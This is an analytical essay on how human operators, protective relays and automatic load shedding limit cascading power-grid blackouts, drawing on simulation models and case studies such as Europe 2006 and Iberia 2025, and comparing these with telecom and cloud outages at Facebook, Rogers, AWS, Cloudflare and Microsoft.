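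Each run of the model starts with the loss of a random line. The program recalculates the flows and trips any overloaded line. Each line that shares a substation with the last one lost also has a small chance *p* of tripping wrongly. At intervals, the program redispatches generation and sheds the least load needed to remove the overloads. With *p* at about 1%, the simulated blackouts had a power-law tail much like the one in NERC's data.

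A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. Major disturbances typically involve four or five hidden failures. If each has probability *p*, a given sequence of five has a probability of about *p*⁵. The western grid had about 150 disturbances in 16 years. If a cascade could start in any of the 60 cycles of current each second, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ disturbances per opportunity, and taking the fifth root gives a *p* of about 0.02. The number of opportunities is arbitrary, but the fifth root reduces its effect, so assuming one opportunity a second would only raise *p* to about 0.05.

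When Chen and colleagues reduced *p*, the tail became steeper but didn't disappear. When they redispatched after every line trip instead of every fourth, the average loss fell by almost 60% and the whole tail moved down. So in this model better relays raise the exponent *a*, while a faster response mostly lowers the constant *C*. The researchers warn that the model leaves out voltage problems and frequency swings, which were decisive in the most recent large European blackout.

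### Europe, 4 November 2006

In 2006 the German grid company E.ON Netz agreed to switch off a double 380,000-volt line so that a new cruise ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. It first planned to do this at 1 a.m. on 5 November, then moved it to 10 p.m. on 4 November at the shipyard's request. It told the neighboring companies, RWE and TenneT, about the new time only at 7 p.m. that evening, when it was too late to reduce the power trades between Germany and the Netherlands. Its staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.

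E.ON's dispatchers switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, which added more than 600 MW to a line between the Landesbergen and Wehrendorf substations. E.ON's relay at one end would trip the line at 3,000 amperes, but RWE's relay at the other would trip it at 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know the lower figure, while RWE said it had told them in an earlier exchange of data and by telephone that evening.

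For almost half an hour E.ON saw no urgent need to change the output of power stations, although it had done so in similar situations before. Under German rules, dispatchers also had to try free measures, such as switching, before paying generators to change their output (redispatch). At 22:08 the current was above RWE's warning level, and RWE asked for immediate action. By then redispatch would have taken too long.

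The dispatchers decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, the conductors to which a substation's lines connect, without running a load-flow calculation to show how the power would then divide among the lines. They expected the current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose by 67. They joined the busbars at 22:10:11, and the line tripped two seconds later.

By 22:10:28 the continental grid had split into three. The first lines tripped because they were overloaded. Then voltage collapsed along the boundary between the separating regions, and distance relays disconnected the lines south of the river Main. UCTE thought this quick separation had prevented mechanical damage to equipment.

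The western island, which stretched from Portugal to Croatia, lost 8,940 MW of imports, about 5% of its supply. As frequency dropped toward 49 Hz, many small generators disconnected because the rules required them to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. About 60% of the wind power and 30% of the combined heat and power plants tripped, but only one large power station did. Frequency stopped falling 11 seconds after the split, mainly because relays had disconnected customers. The western island shed about 17,000 MW of demand in total, all but 663 MW of it automatically.

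UCTE attributes about 9,000 MW of this to the lost imports and the rest to generators that tripped. The settings on small generators therefore nearly doubled the size of the blackout, which affected more than 15 million households. Even so, about 91% of the western island's demand stayed connected, without any operator choosing whom to disconnect. Operators shortened the outage by starting 16,800 MW of generation by hand, and rejoined the three islands within 38 minutes.

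Automatic devices handled surplus generation less well. The north-eastern island had over 10,000 MW too much, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 Hz. Wind farms there tripped and then reconnected automatically, outside the grid companies' control, which overloaded more lines.

This event counts against premise 4 more clearly than any other here. People started the cascade and missed a window of about half an hour in which they could have prevented it. Relays then determined how large it became.

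### Great Britain in 2019 and South Australia in 2016

Relays also contained a smaller cascade in Great Britain on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and other relays cleared the fault normally. But an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected almost at once. Frequency steadied near 49.1 Hz until another unit at the power station tripped. When frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the lightning, relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand. The network companies restored power to all of them within 45 minutes.

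The same defence failed in South Australia on 28 September 2016. Tornadoes damaged transmission lines, and voltage dipped six times within two minutes. The Australian market operator's inquiry found that several wind farms had a setting, unknown to the operator, that limited how many dips they would ride through in a short period. They cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The link to neighboring Victoria took up the shortfall, overloaded and tripped, and South Australia lost about half its supply.

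For a loss that large and an *H* of 2 seconds, the formula for falling frequency gives about 6 Hz per second, close to the rate recorded. The load-shedding relays had roughly half a second to act, which was too little time, and the whole state lost power. The wind farms' setting was much like a hidden failure, because it had no effect until several dips came close together.

### Iberia, 28 April 2025

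The Iberian blackout came from excessive voltage, unlike the other cascades in this section, which involved overloaded lines or too little generation. Load shedding was therefore the wrong remedy.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power and a heavily loaded one absorbs it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through the lines.

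ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, had a panel of 49 experts investigate the blackout. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at about 10:30. At 12:03 and at about 12:19 the grid began to oscillate, with generators in different places speeding up and slowing down against each other. In its summary of the panel's findings, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2026) says the first oscillation came from a power plant in Badajoz and may have set off the second, which involved a much wider area.

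The operators followed a protocol agreed with France. They put more lines into service and adjusted the flow across the border, which damped the oscillations. These steps also left less power on each line, so voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range.

Operators in Spain could also lower voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which they connect and disconnect by hand. POWER reports that they had disconnected some of these reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, only minutes before voltage began its final rise at 12:32. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at that point, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

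*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. EPRI points out that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks the grid's security, which typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who was blamed, paid for the review.

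Generators could have controlled voltage faster than anyone switching reactors, but few did so effectively. Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. Only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, according to a presentation from Cambridge's energy policy group, EPRG (2026).

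| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage rises quickly and small generators begin to disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips in Granada, with the loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays have opened all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |
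| 12:33:30 | The peninsula's grid has collapsed |

The last of these times comes from a Spanish government committee. The fast phase lasted about 90 seconds if counted from the first small losses, or 33 seconds if counted from the transformer trip in Granada. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at others and caused them to disconnect. The voltage margin was already small. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, and Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts.

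As frequency dropped, relays disconnected pumps and then customers, as they had in 2006. But each disconnection reduced the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. ENTSO-E concluded that automatic load shedding could not stop a blackout of this kind, and EPRI adds that it can sometimes make overvoltage worse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that more inertia (a larger *H*) would not have preserved the connection to Europe either.

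Automatic separation protected the rest of the continent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports a very short disruption in a small part of south-west France and no significant disturbance elsewhere.

Red Eléctrica, citing the panel, says that at least nine generation facilities disconnected automatically when they should not have, while voltage on the transmission grid was still within limits. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout did not occur if the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. Hidden failures and weak automatic control may therefore both have contributed, but nobody can say how much each did, because many generators had no usable fault recordings. According to a passage of the panel's report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), this kept the panel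 from finding out why some units tripped.

The official scale for grid incidents would also have excluded the main warning sign. According to an extract published by gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal*, voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. If relays had somehow ended the cascade at 12:33:18, Spain would have had no voltage violation under that scale.

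### The panel's recommendations and Red Eléctrica's reply

The panel recommended that grid operators combine static devices, such as reactors, with dynamic ones that adjust continuously. According to the trade site Enlit World, the panel also wanted operators to keep enough dynamic capacity in reserve for rapid voltage changes and to set their alarms accordingly. It also recommended automatically activating devices such as shunt reactors, because so much reactor capacity had stood unused. ENTSO-E also wants the automatic defence plans, which were designed around falling frequency, to account for fast voltage changes.

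Red Eléctrica replied on the day of publication that it had not failed and that the report identified no breach by the company that could have caused the blackout. It promised to study the remaining recommendations and carry out those that were feasible in Spain and within its control. In an earlier statement, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that static devices cannot replace the dynamic control that certain generators must provide. If so, automatic switching of the reactors might have gained time without preventing the collapse.

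A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reported that plants with 12,500 MW of capacity had joined a new voltage-control service, including 4,500 MW of renewables, cogeneration and waste plants. Spain is moving part of voltage control from people to machines because people were too slow. This is the opposite of the worry in premise 3, although the nine incorrect trips show that somebody has to check the settings.

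### How long people had in each event

In the table below, the time people had to intervene runs from the first serious trouble to the start of the fast phase. The boundary is a matter of judgement in several cases.

| Event | Time people had | Length of fast phase | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, July 1977 | 52 minutes | 7 minutes | Con Edison's whole system was down |
| Western US, December 1994 | Under a minute | Seconds | Separation into four islands |
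| Western US, 2 July 1996 | 23 seconds | 5 seconds | Separation into five islands and automatic load shedding |
| Western US, 3 July 1996 | Enough to act | None | Manual load shedding |
| Ohio and the Northeast, August 2003 | About an hour | About 7 minutes | Distance, dense networks and balanced islands |
| Italy, September 2003 | 24 minutes | 2.5 minutes | The Italian grid collapsed after separation |
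| Europe, November 2006 | 31 minutes | 26 seconds | Separation and automatic load shedding |
| US Southwest, September 2011 | 11 minutes | Under a minute | The San Diego area collapsed after separation |
| South Australia, September 2016 | Almost none | Under 2 minutes | The state's grid collapsed after separation |
| Great Britain, August 2019 | Almost none | 76 seconds | Automatic load shedding |
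| Texas, 15 February 2021 | Hours, then 9 minutes on the relay timers | None | Manual load shedding |
| Central US, 16 February 2021 | Minutes | None | Manual load shedding and import cuts |
| Wyoming, 13 November | None | 6 seconds | Part of the grid collapsed after separation |
| Iberia, April 2025 | 29 minutes | 90 seconds | The peninsula's grid collapsed after separation |

Hardly any customers had lost power when the fast phase began in Italy in 2003, Europe in 2006 and Iberia in 2025. The outages then grew quickly through the intermediate sizes to thousands of megawatts. This is more informative than the fact that people ended only the events that never reached a fast phase, which is true by definition.

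If most large blackouts develop this way, the most realistic version of the stopped-growth model is the one in which people can act only below 300 MW, so losing the operators would make large blackouts more frequent without changing the exponent. Texas is the main exception, since operators there were still preventing a collapse after ordering 5,000 MW of cuts.

Premise 4 is too strong, because automatic load shedding and separation have limited large cascades without human help. But load shedding, which worked when western Europe lost 5% of its supply, failed when South Australia lost half, and it was the wrong response in Iberia. It protects against failures of the kind its designers expected, at about the speed they expected. New equipment can change both the kind of failure and its speed, and data centres that disconnect themselves from the grid have begun to do so.

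## Cascade models with and without human operators

A simulation can run the same cascade with and without operators, which is impossible for real blackouts such as those of 1977 and 2003. Most models aren't built to make this comparison. Their assumptions about operators range from perfect control to frequent error, and the results depend heavily on which assumption is used.

### OPA and the perfect operator

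The group behind the critical-point explanation of the heavy tail tested it with a grid model called OPA. Dobson and colleagues describe how it simulates a grid at peak demand, with at most one cascade a day:

1. One or more lines fail at random.
2. An optimisation program changes the output of power stations to keep the remaining lines within their limits. It treats disconnecting customers as very expensive, so it does this only when it has to.
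3. Any line that was overloaded in step 2 fails with a fixed probability.
4. If more lines have failed, the program repeats steps 2 and 3. Otherwise the cascade is over.

The program in step 2 acts like an ideal operator. It uses the flow on every line to find the cheapest remedy and applies it before anything else can fail. It is never late, because OPA doesn't track time within a cascade. A researcher can't just remove the program to model a grid without operators, because it also sheds the load that relays would shed on a real grid. Dobson and colleagues say that OPA does not try to capture human factors.

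Even with a simulated operator whose every response is prompt and correct, a version of the OPA model in which the grid slowly evolves produced a power-law tail much like the one in the North American data. We therefore can't infer from a heavy tail in the records whether people were holding cascades back.

### An operator who may do nothing

*Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* gives the operator a clock and the chance to get things wrong. An overloaded line in this model heats up gradually and fails when it reaches a critical temperature *T*c. If it starts at temperature *T*₀ and its new load would eventually heat it to *T*e, it fails after a time

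*t* = (1/*ν*) × ln[(*T*e − *T*₀)/(*T*e − *T*c)],

where *ν* measures how fast the line sheds heat. A slightly overloaded line has a *T*e just above *T*c and lasts a long time, while a badly overloaded one fails quickly. As lines fail and the rest carry more, the operator has less and less time for each decision.

While a line is heating, the simulated operator switches it off to protect it, misreads its condition and does nothing, or redispatches generation and sheds load until the overload is gone. The researcher chooses the probability of each response. A line that overheats needs repair, but one that the operator switches off in time can go back into service.

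The paper follows one disturbance on a grid with 133 lines and about 2,000 MW of demand. Four high-voltage lines fail together, which loads two others to about 120% of their rating and two more to 108%. The last column below is the load lost multiplied by the duration.

| Response | Load lost (MW) | Duration (hours) | Energy not served (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 | 21.3 | 20,700 |
| Shed load | 108 | 25.0 | 2,700 |
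| Shed load and redispatch | 73 | 25.0 | 1,800 |

When operators did not respond, the first two overloaded lines disconnected after 3.6 hours, and the south-east of the grid was blacked out 38 minutes later. The grid therefore lost 9 to 13 times as many megawatts as it did when operators acted.

Unlike the other models here, this one compares outcomes with and without an operator. But it covers a single disturbance, chosen to cut the large northern power stations off from the south-east, so it can't show how an operator would change the distribution of outage sizes. The operator also had 3.6 hours before the next line failed, whereas the San Bernardino line in 2003 could carry its extra load for only about 15 minutes.

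In US records, the 974 MW loss would appear as an ordinary large blackout. The 108 MW cut would just exceed the 100 MW threshold for reporting deliberate load shedding. The 73 MW cut would fall below it, although the utility might still have to report the loss of four lines.

In a second experiment, lines failed at random over a long period and the operator always responded. The researchers varied how much flow the operator would accept on a line, as a fraction of its rating. Keeping flows at or below the full rating worked best. Keeping them below 90% of the rating led to about 30 times as much unserved energy per hour. Dividing the hourly figures by the per-event figures gives only about a third more events, but each left about 23 times as much energy unserved.

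Overcautious operators can therefore make the recorded outages larger, even if they prevent cascades. The ratio of 30 can't be applied to a real grid, because the researchers did not fit their failure rates to utility data. They also left the distribution of event sizes for later work, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to its tail.

### Operators who make mistakes under stress

Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues (2018) examined the tail in *Impacts of Operators’ Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*. They used the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard 186-line test grid on which the OPA group had also run its model.

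Their model is a Markov chain, so the chance of each step depends only on the present state. The state is the number of failed lines, the conditions the operators are working under, and whether the cascade has ended. At each step, either the cascade stops or one more line fails. The model is close to the stopped-growth model, but progress is measured in failed lines instead of minutes.

The chance of stopping at each step is *P*stop × *g*. *P*stop comes from simulations of the grid in which operators always respond correctly. The factor *g* reduces it to allow for human error:

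*g* = 1 − *b* × (probability of human error),

where *b* sets how much harm an error does.

The error probabilities come from SPAR-H, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It starts from a basic error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, or 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by factors for the working conditions. Extra time divides the rate by 10, barely enough time multiplies it by 10, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5.

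Wang and colleagues defined four levels of time and stress. The table shows what their settings imply at the diagnosis rate.

| Level | Failed lines | Conditions | Error probability | *b* | Share of the stopping chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5, all small | Extra time, normal stress | 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 6 to 10, or a medium-sized line | Normal time, high stress | 0.02 | 2.5 | 95% |
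| 3 | 11 to 50, or a large line | Barely enough time, extreme stress | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 4 | More than 50 | Too little time | 1 | 0 | 100% |

At level 4 the operators are certain to fail, but *b* is zero because Wang and colleagues assume that human actions no longer have any effect.

They chose the values of *b* themselves and made *b* largest at the start of a cascade, reasoning that early mistakes do the most damage. But SPAR-H assigns early mistakes such a low probability that the first two levels hardly change the results. Almost the whole effect comes from level 3, where operators misdiagnose the problem half the time.

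The simulated cascades began with two failed lines. Relays could disconnect a line at 70% of its nominal capacity, and 30% of demand could not be shed. When demand was 75% of generating capacity and operators made no errors, the distribution of blackout sizes fell off exponentially. Adding human error gave it a power-law tail. When demand was 90% of capacity, the distribution had a power-law tail even without human error.

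The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to *P*stop helps to explain this. At 75% loading with perfect operators, once about ten lines have failed, the cascade has a 6% chance of stopping after each further failure. Level 3 errors cut this to 1.5%. As a result, the share of cascades with 11 failed lines that go on to exceed 50 rises from 8% to 55%. If the error probability starts from the rate for actions instead of the rate for diagnosis, the share rises only to 10%, so the result depends heavily on which kind of mistake the operators are assumed to make.

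At 90% loading, the same formula gives a cascade no chance of stopping midway, so human error can't lower that chance. Taken literally, the formula would produce a gap at intermediate sizes instead of a smooth power law. Wang and colleagues identify the tails from the shape of the plotted curves and don't report exponents, so "power law" is best read loosely here.

They also tried a grid on which relays tripped lines only at 90% of capacity and operators could shed almost all demand. The distribution stayed close to exponential at every loading they tested, even with human error. At 75% loading with error-prone operators at level 3, the formula gives the cascade about a 6% chance of stopping on this grid, about the same as with perfect operators on the first grid. In this model, better relay settings and more freedom to shed load can make up for a good deal of human error, which supports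 the opponents of premise 4.

### What the comparison leaves out

Wang and colleagues compare fallible operators with perfect ones and never run the model without operators, so the change from an exponential to a power-law tail can't be read as the effect of removing operators. If the real operators behind the historical record were as fallible as the simulated ones, the record already includes their mistakes.

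The way errors enter the model makes it hard to infer one comparison from the other. The factor *g* reduces the whole chance of stopping, including any part due to relays or the layout of the grid. In the notation of the stopped-growth model, human error turns a stopping rate of *h* + *a* into *g*(*h* + *a*), while removing people would leave *a*. Level 3 errors cut the stopping chance to a quarter, so they would be equivalent to removing the operators only if people accounted for three-quarters of the stopping at that stage. If relays and physics accounted for more than a quarter, the model would make a fallible operator worse than none. That can happen, as in Europe in 2006, but it shouldn't be typical.

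Wang and colleagues also used only two of the eight factors in SPAR-H, time and stress. Another factor multiplies the error rate by 50 when displays are missing or misleading, which is roughly what happened in Ohio in 2003. Including it would make errors likely even in the first minutes of a cascade, when the model assigns operators an error rate near zero.

Because human error has no effect after 50 lines have failed, cascades that get that far behave the same way in both versions of the model. Human error makes these cascades more common but does not change the relative frequency of sizes above 50 lines. The stopped-growth model predicted the same result for operators who can act only in the slow phase. In both that model and the one by Wang and colleagues, the result follows from an assumption about when operators can affect the cascade.

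### How preventing small blackouts can make large ones likelier

All of these comparisons keep the grid fixed, but over decades companies decide how much to build partly based on how often the grid fails. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) models this by including demand growth, engineers' responses to failures and new generating capacity.

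In this version of OPA, demand rises slightly every day. After a blackout, the model slightly raises the limits of the lines involved. Dobson and colleagues put the growth in demand at about 2% a year, so a line with 10% to spare would reach its limit in about five years if its flow grew at the same pace. Demand growth and line upgrades balance near the critical point.

The group then tested a policy that imitates competent control-room operators. Whenever the number of overloaded lines was below a set limit, the program kept the overloads from causing failures. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large blackouts were more frequent than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until one fire escapes control and becomes enormous.

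In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues also used a simulated grid with upgrades to study attempts to reduce blackout risk. *The Dynamics of Blackouts in Power Transmission Systems and other Infrastructure Systems*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, lists four papers on such attempts and describes their results as often counterintuitive. The same group wrote all four, so they don't independently confirm the effect. Dobson and colleagues also regard it as an open question how close real grids are to this kind of balance.

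If the effect is real, it complicates premise 1. Operators who stopped cascades made the recorded blackouts smaller at the time, but their success may also have let companies run the grid closer to its limits, which would have made later blackouts worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that companies invest just enough to hold a grid at λ = 0.95, where each failure causes 0.95 further failures on average. One grid has never had operators, while a second has operators who prevent one follow-on failure in five. Both settle at 0.95, but the second carries more load. Without its operators, its λ would be 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19.

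The two grids would have similar failure records, so nobody could tell from the cascade sizes alone that operators were intervening on the second. If the operators left, about 30% of disturbances that began with a single failure on the second grid would keep growing until nothing was left to fail, assuming a Poisson number of follow-on failures. Every cascade on the first grid would still die out.

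In this example, the record badly understates the danger just after the operators leave, but becomes roughly right again once companies have upgraded the grid. If software were instead better than people at containing small failures, the grid could carry still more load, and the largest blackouts would come when the software failed.

Real grids have some protection against this. The N-1 rule limits how heavily operators can load the lines, however skilled they are. Dobson and colleagues note that engineers also respond to near misses, though less strongly than to blackouts, so an event like the one on 3 July 1996 can still lead to improvements. A manual cut of 300 MW is itself an outage that the utility has to explain. The feedback should therefore be strongest when operators clear overloads without disconnecting customers, because those successes are the easiest to overlook.

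### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would put the same disturbances through one model several times, changing only the response:

- nobody acts, and relays disconnect overloaded equipment but do not shed load;
- relays also shed load automatically;
- simulated operators act as well, with realistic delays and mistakes;
- software replaces the operators, with its own delays and mistakes.

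Each disturbance would then have a known size with and without people, information that outage records lack. Researchers could compare the second and third runs to find the effect of human operators, and the third and fourth to find the effect of replacing them with software. The reinforcement-learning controller in *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* is one candidate.

The model would have to track time, as the heating model does, to represent a late response. It would also have to include voltage. OPA and the heating model both use a linear approximation that leaves voltage out, so neither could produce a cascade like the one in Iberia.

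Operators' delays and mistakes would be the hardest part to model accurately. Researchers could time real operators in training simulators and include sessions in which the alarms had silently failed. They should record the whole spread of response times, since a few operators who never act can affect the tail of the outage-size distribution more than the average delay does.

The number of runs needed is manageable. If 1 cascade in 400 exceeds 3,000 MW with operators present, as in the earlier worked example, 40,000 simulated cascades would give about 100 that large, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10%.

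Researchers could then plot the share of blackouts above each size on logarithmic scales, with and without operators. Parallel curves in the upper tail would mean that operators affect how often large blackouts happen but not the exponent. If the curves moved further apart as size increased, operators would also be making the tail steeper, and a fit to the historical record would get both the frequency and the exponent wrong. If the curves met at the largest sizes, opponents of the claim would be right about the largest blackouts, which matter most.

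To account for the feedback, researchers would need to run the comparison on today's grid and again on a grid that companies upgrade over several decades in response to its blackouts. The difference between the two results would show how long a correction for the loss of operators stays valid.

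## Fast spread and human-paced recovery in telecom and computing outages

Outages in telephone and computer networks provide another way to check premise 1, that people limited the recorded sizes. The size of a network outage depends on its extent, the number of customers or machines that lose service, and its duration, how long they go without it. Multiplying the two gives customer-hours, the counterpart of energy not served in a blackout.

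Grid operators can influence both how far an outage spreads and how quickly service recovers. But in most of the network outages below, software determined the extent of the outage within minutes, before anyone understood the fault, and engineers then spent hours or days restoring service.

### AT&T, January 1990

AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed on 15 January 1990 because its switches kept resetting each other. One switch in New York developed a minor fault, went out of service for a few seconds to reset, and then signaled to its neighbors that it was back. A flaw in a software update installed the previous month made a neighbor reset too if it received a second message from the returning switch while still processing the first. When that neighbor came back, it made its own neighbors reset in the same way.

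The resets spread to all 114 of the company's long-distance switches, and the disruption lasted about nine hours. Engineers ended it by reducing the message load on the network that the switches used to signal to each other. With fewer messages, a second one rarely arrived at the wrong moment, and the resets died out. In the branching model's terms, the engineers lowered λ without first removing the flaw.

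### Facebook and Rogers: engineers locked out

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the fibre network that links the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to check the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the whole network. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers are programmed to withdraw the routes that bring traffic to them if they cannot reach a data centre, on the assumption that their own connection is bad. This makes sense when one site loses its connection, but the backbone failure made every site withdraw its routes at once. The DNS servers still worked,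 but nobody could reach them. Generators that share a trip setting can fail together in a similar way.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from another company, Cloudflare. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and facebook.com stopped resolving about ten minutes later. It resolved again at 21:20.

Much of the delay came from difficulty reaching the equipment. The outage had cut both the engineers' normal access and their backup route, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. Once the backbone was up, engineers restored services gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. They had practised gradual restoration in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but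 had never simulated the loss of the backbone.

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, had similar problems on 8 July 2022. The Canadian regulator commissioned Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which gives an unusually full timeline, although the published version omits some details.

At 4:43 a.m. Rogers staff deleted a filter from routers that pass traffic to the core of the network. The filter had limited how much routing data reached the core, and without it the core routers received far more than they could hold in memory. They began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 none could process traffic. More than 12 million customers lost services including mobile phone and home internet, and many emergency calls failed. A limit on how much routing data each core router would accept could have prevented the failure, but Rogers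 had not set one.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage. The network that engineers used to manage the routers depended on the same core network that had failed, so it went down too, and staff could not read the error logs at first. Many of them also relied on Rogers phones, and the company had to send competitors' SIM cards to its sites so that they could talk to each other. Engineers had made several changes that night, and they first reversed the wrong one.

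Service was largely back by 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the core failed. If Rogers had found the cause in one hour instead of 14, and the repairs had taken as long as they did, the outage would have lasted about 13 hours and caused roughly half as many customer-hours of lost service. A human response that took even 15 minutes would have been too late to reduce the extent of the outage.

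### AWS, October 2025: an empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other companies from groups of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025 its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia became unreachable, because two copies of the same program had interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* sets out the sequence:

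1. A planning program regularly produces a new list of the addresses at which customers can reach the database. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, independently publish these lists in DNS.
2. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the published one, and then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, another Enactor published a much newer list and started deleting old ones.
4. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
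5. The clean-up then deleted that old list, which left the database with no addresses at all.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. New connections failed immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source 50 minutes later and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

The disruption continued for almost another 12 hours in other services, including EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server, and many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 the software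 had renewed every lease.

Automatic protection also removed equipment that was working. Health checks marked new machines as unhealthy when their network settings had not yet arrived, then took capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back. A relay can similarly trip a sound line during an overload, but grid operators rarely have hours to override it.

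The boundary between regions limited the outage's extent much more than people did. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, and virtual machines already running in Virginia kept running. The boundary was imperfect because some sign-ins elsewhere in the world depended on Virginia.

### Bad files at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 it sent its whole network a file that crashed its own software. The file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change in database permissions had filled the file with duplicates. The software could accept at most 200 traits, against about 60 in normal use, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

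A database query generated the file every five minutes. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that many sites using Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes of the outage starting.

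Serious errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the damage somewhat by routing two services around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped the system from producing and distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an older file.

CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. According to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the update required a 21st input where the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the machine.

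CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The withdrawal limited the outage's extent, because computers that came online later did not receive the bad file. But many of the affected machines crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file, often in person, which took some organisations days.

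### Microsoft, November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is the closest of these cases to a power-grid cascade. It began in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect, specific to these servers, that made them unresponsive under heavy load.

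According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, which quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, the defect came with a change that Microsoft began rolling out gradually in July. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

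About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, to the gateways that handled email. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, which by itself puts about 16% more load on the remaining servers. Nothing failed until American traffic reached its daily peak. People could have moved the Teams traffic back during those 15 hours, which were a kind of slow phase, but nobody knew the defect existed, and each warning sign was a normal part of operations.

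When servers began to fail, traffic software sent their users to other servers, as designed. The added load made those servers fail too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the original traffic, each server would have faced five times its usual load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies the 80% figure only to North America, whereas Lamanna's statement applies it to the whole fleet.

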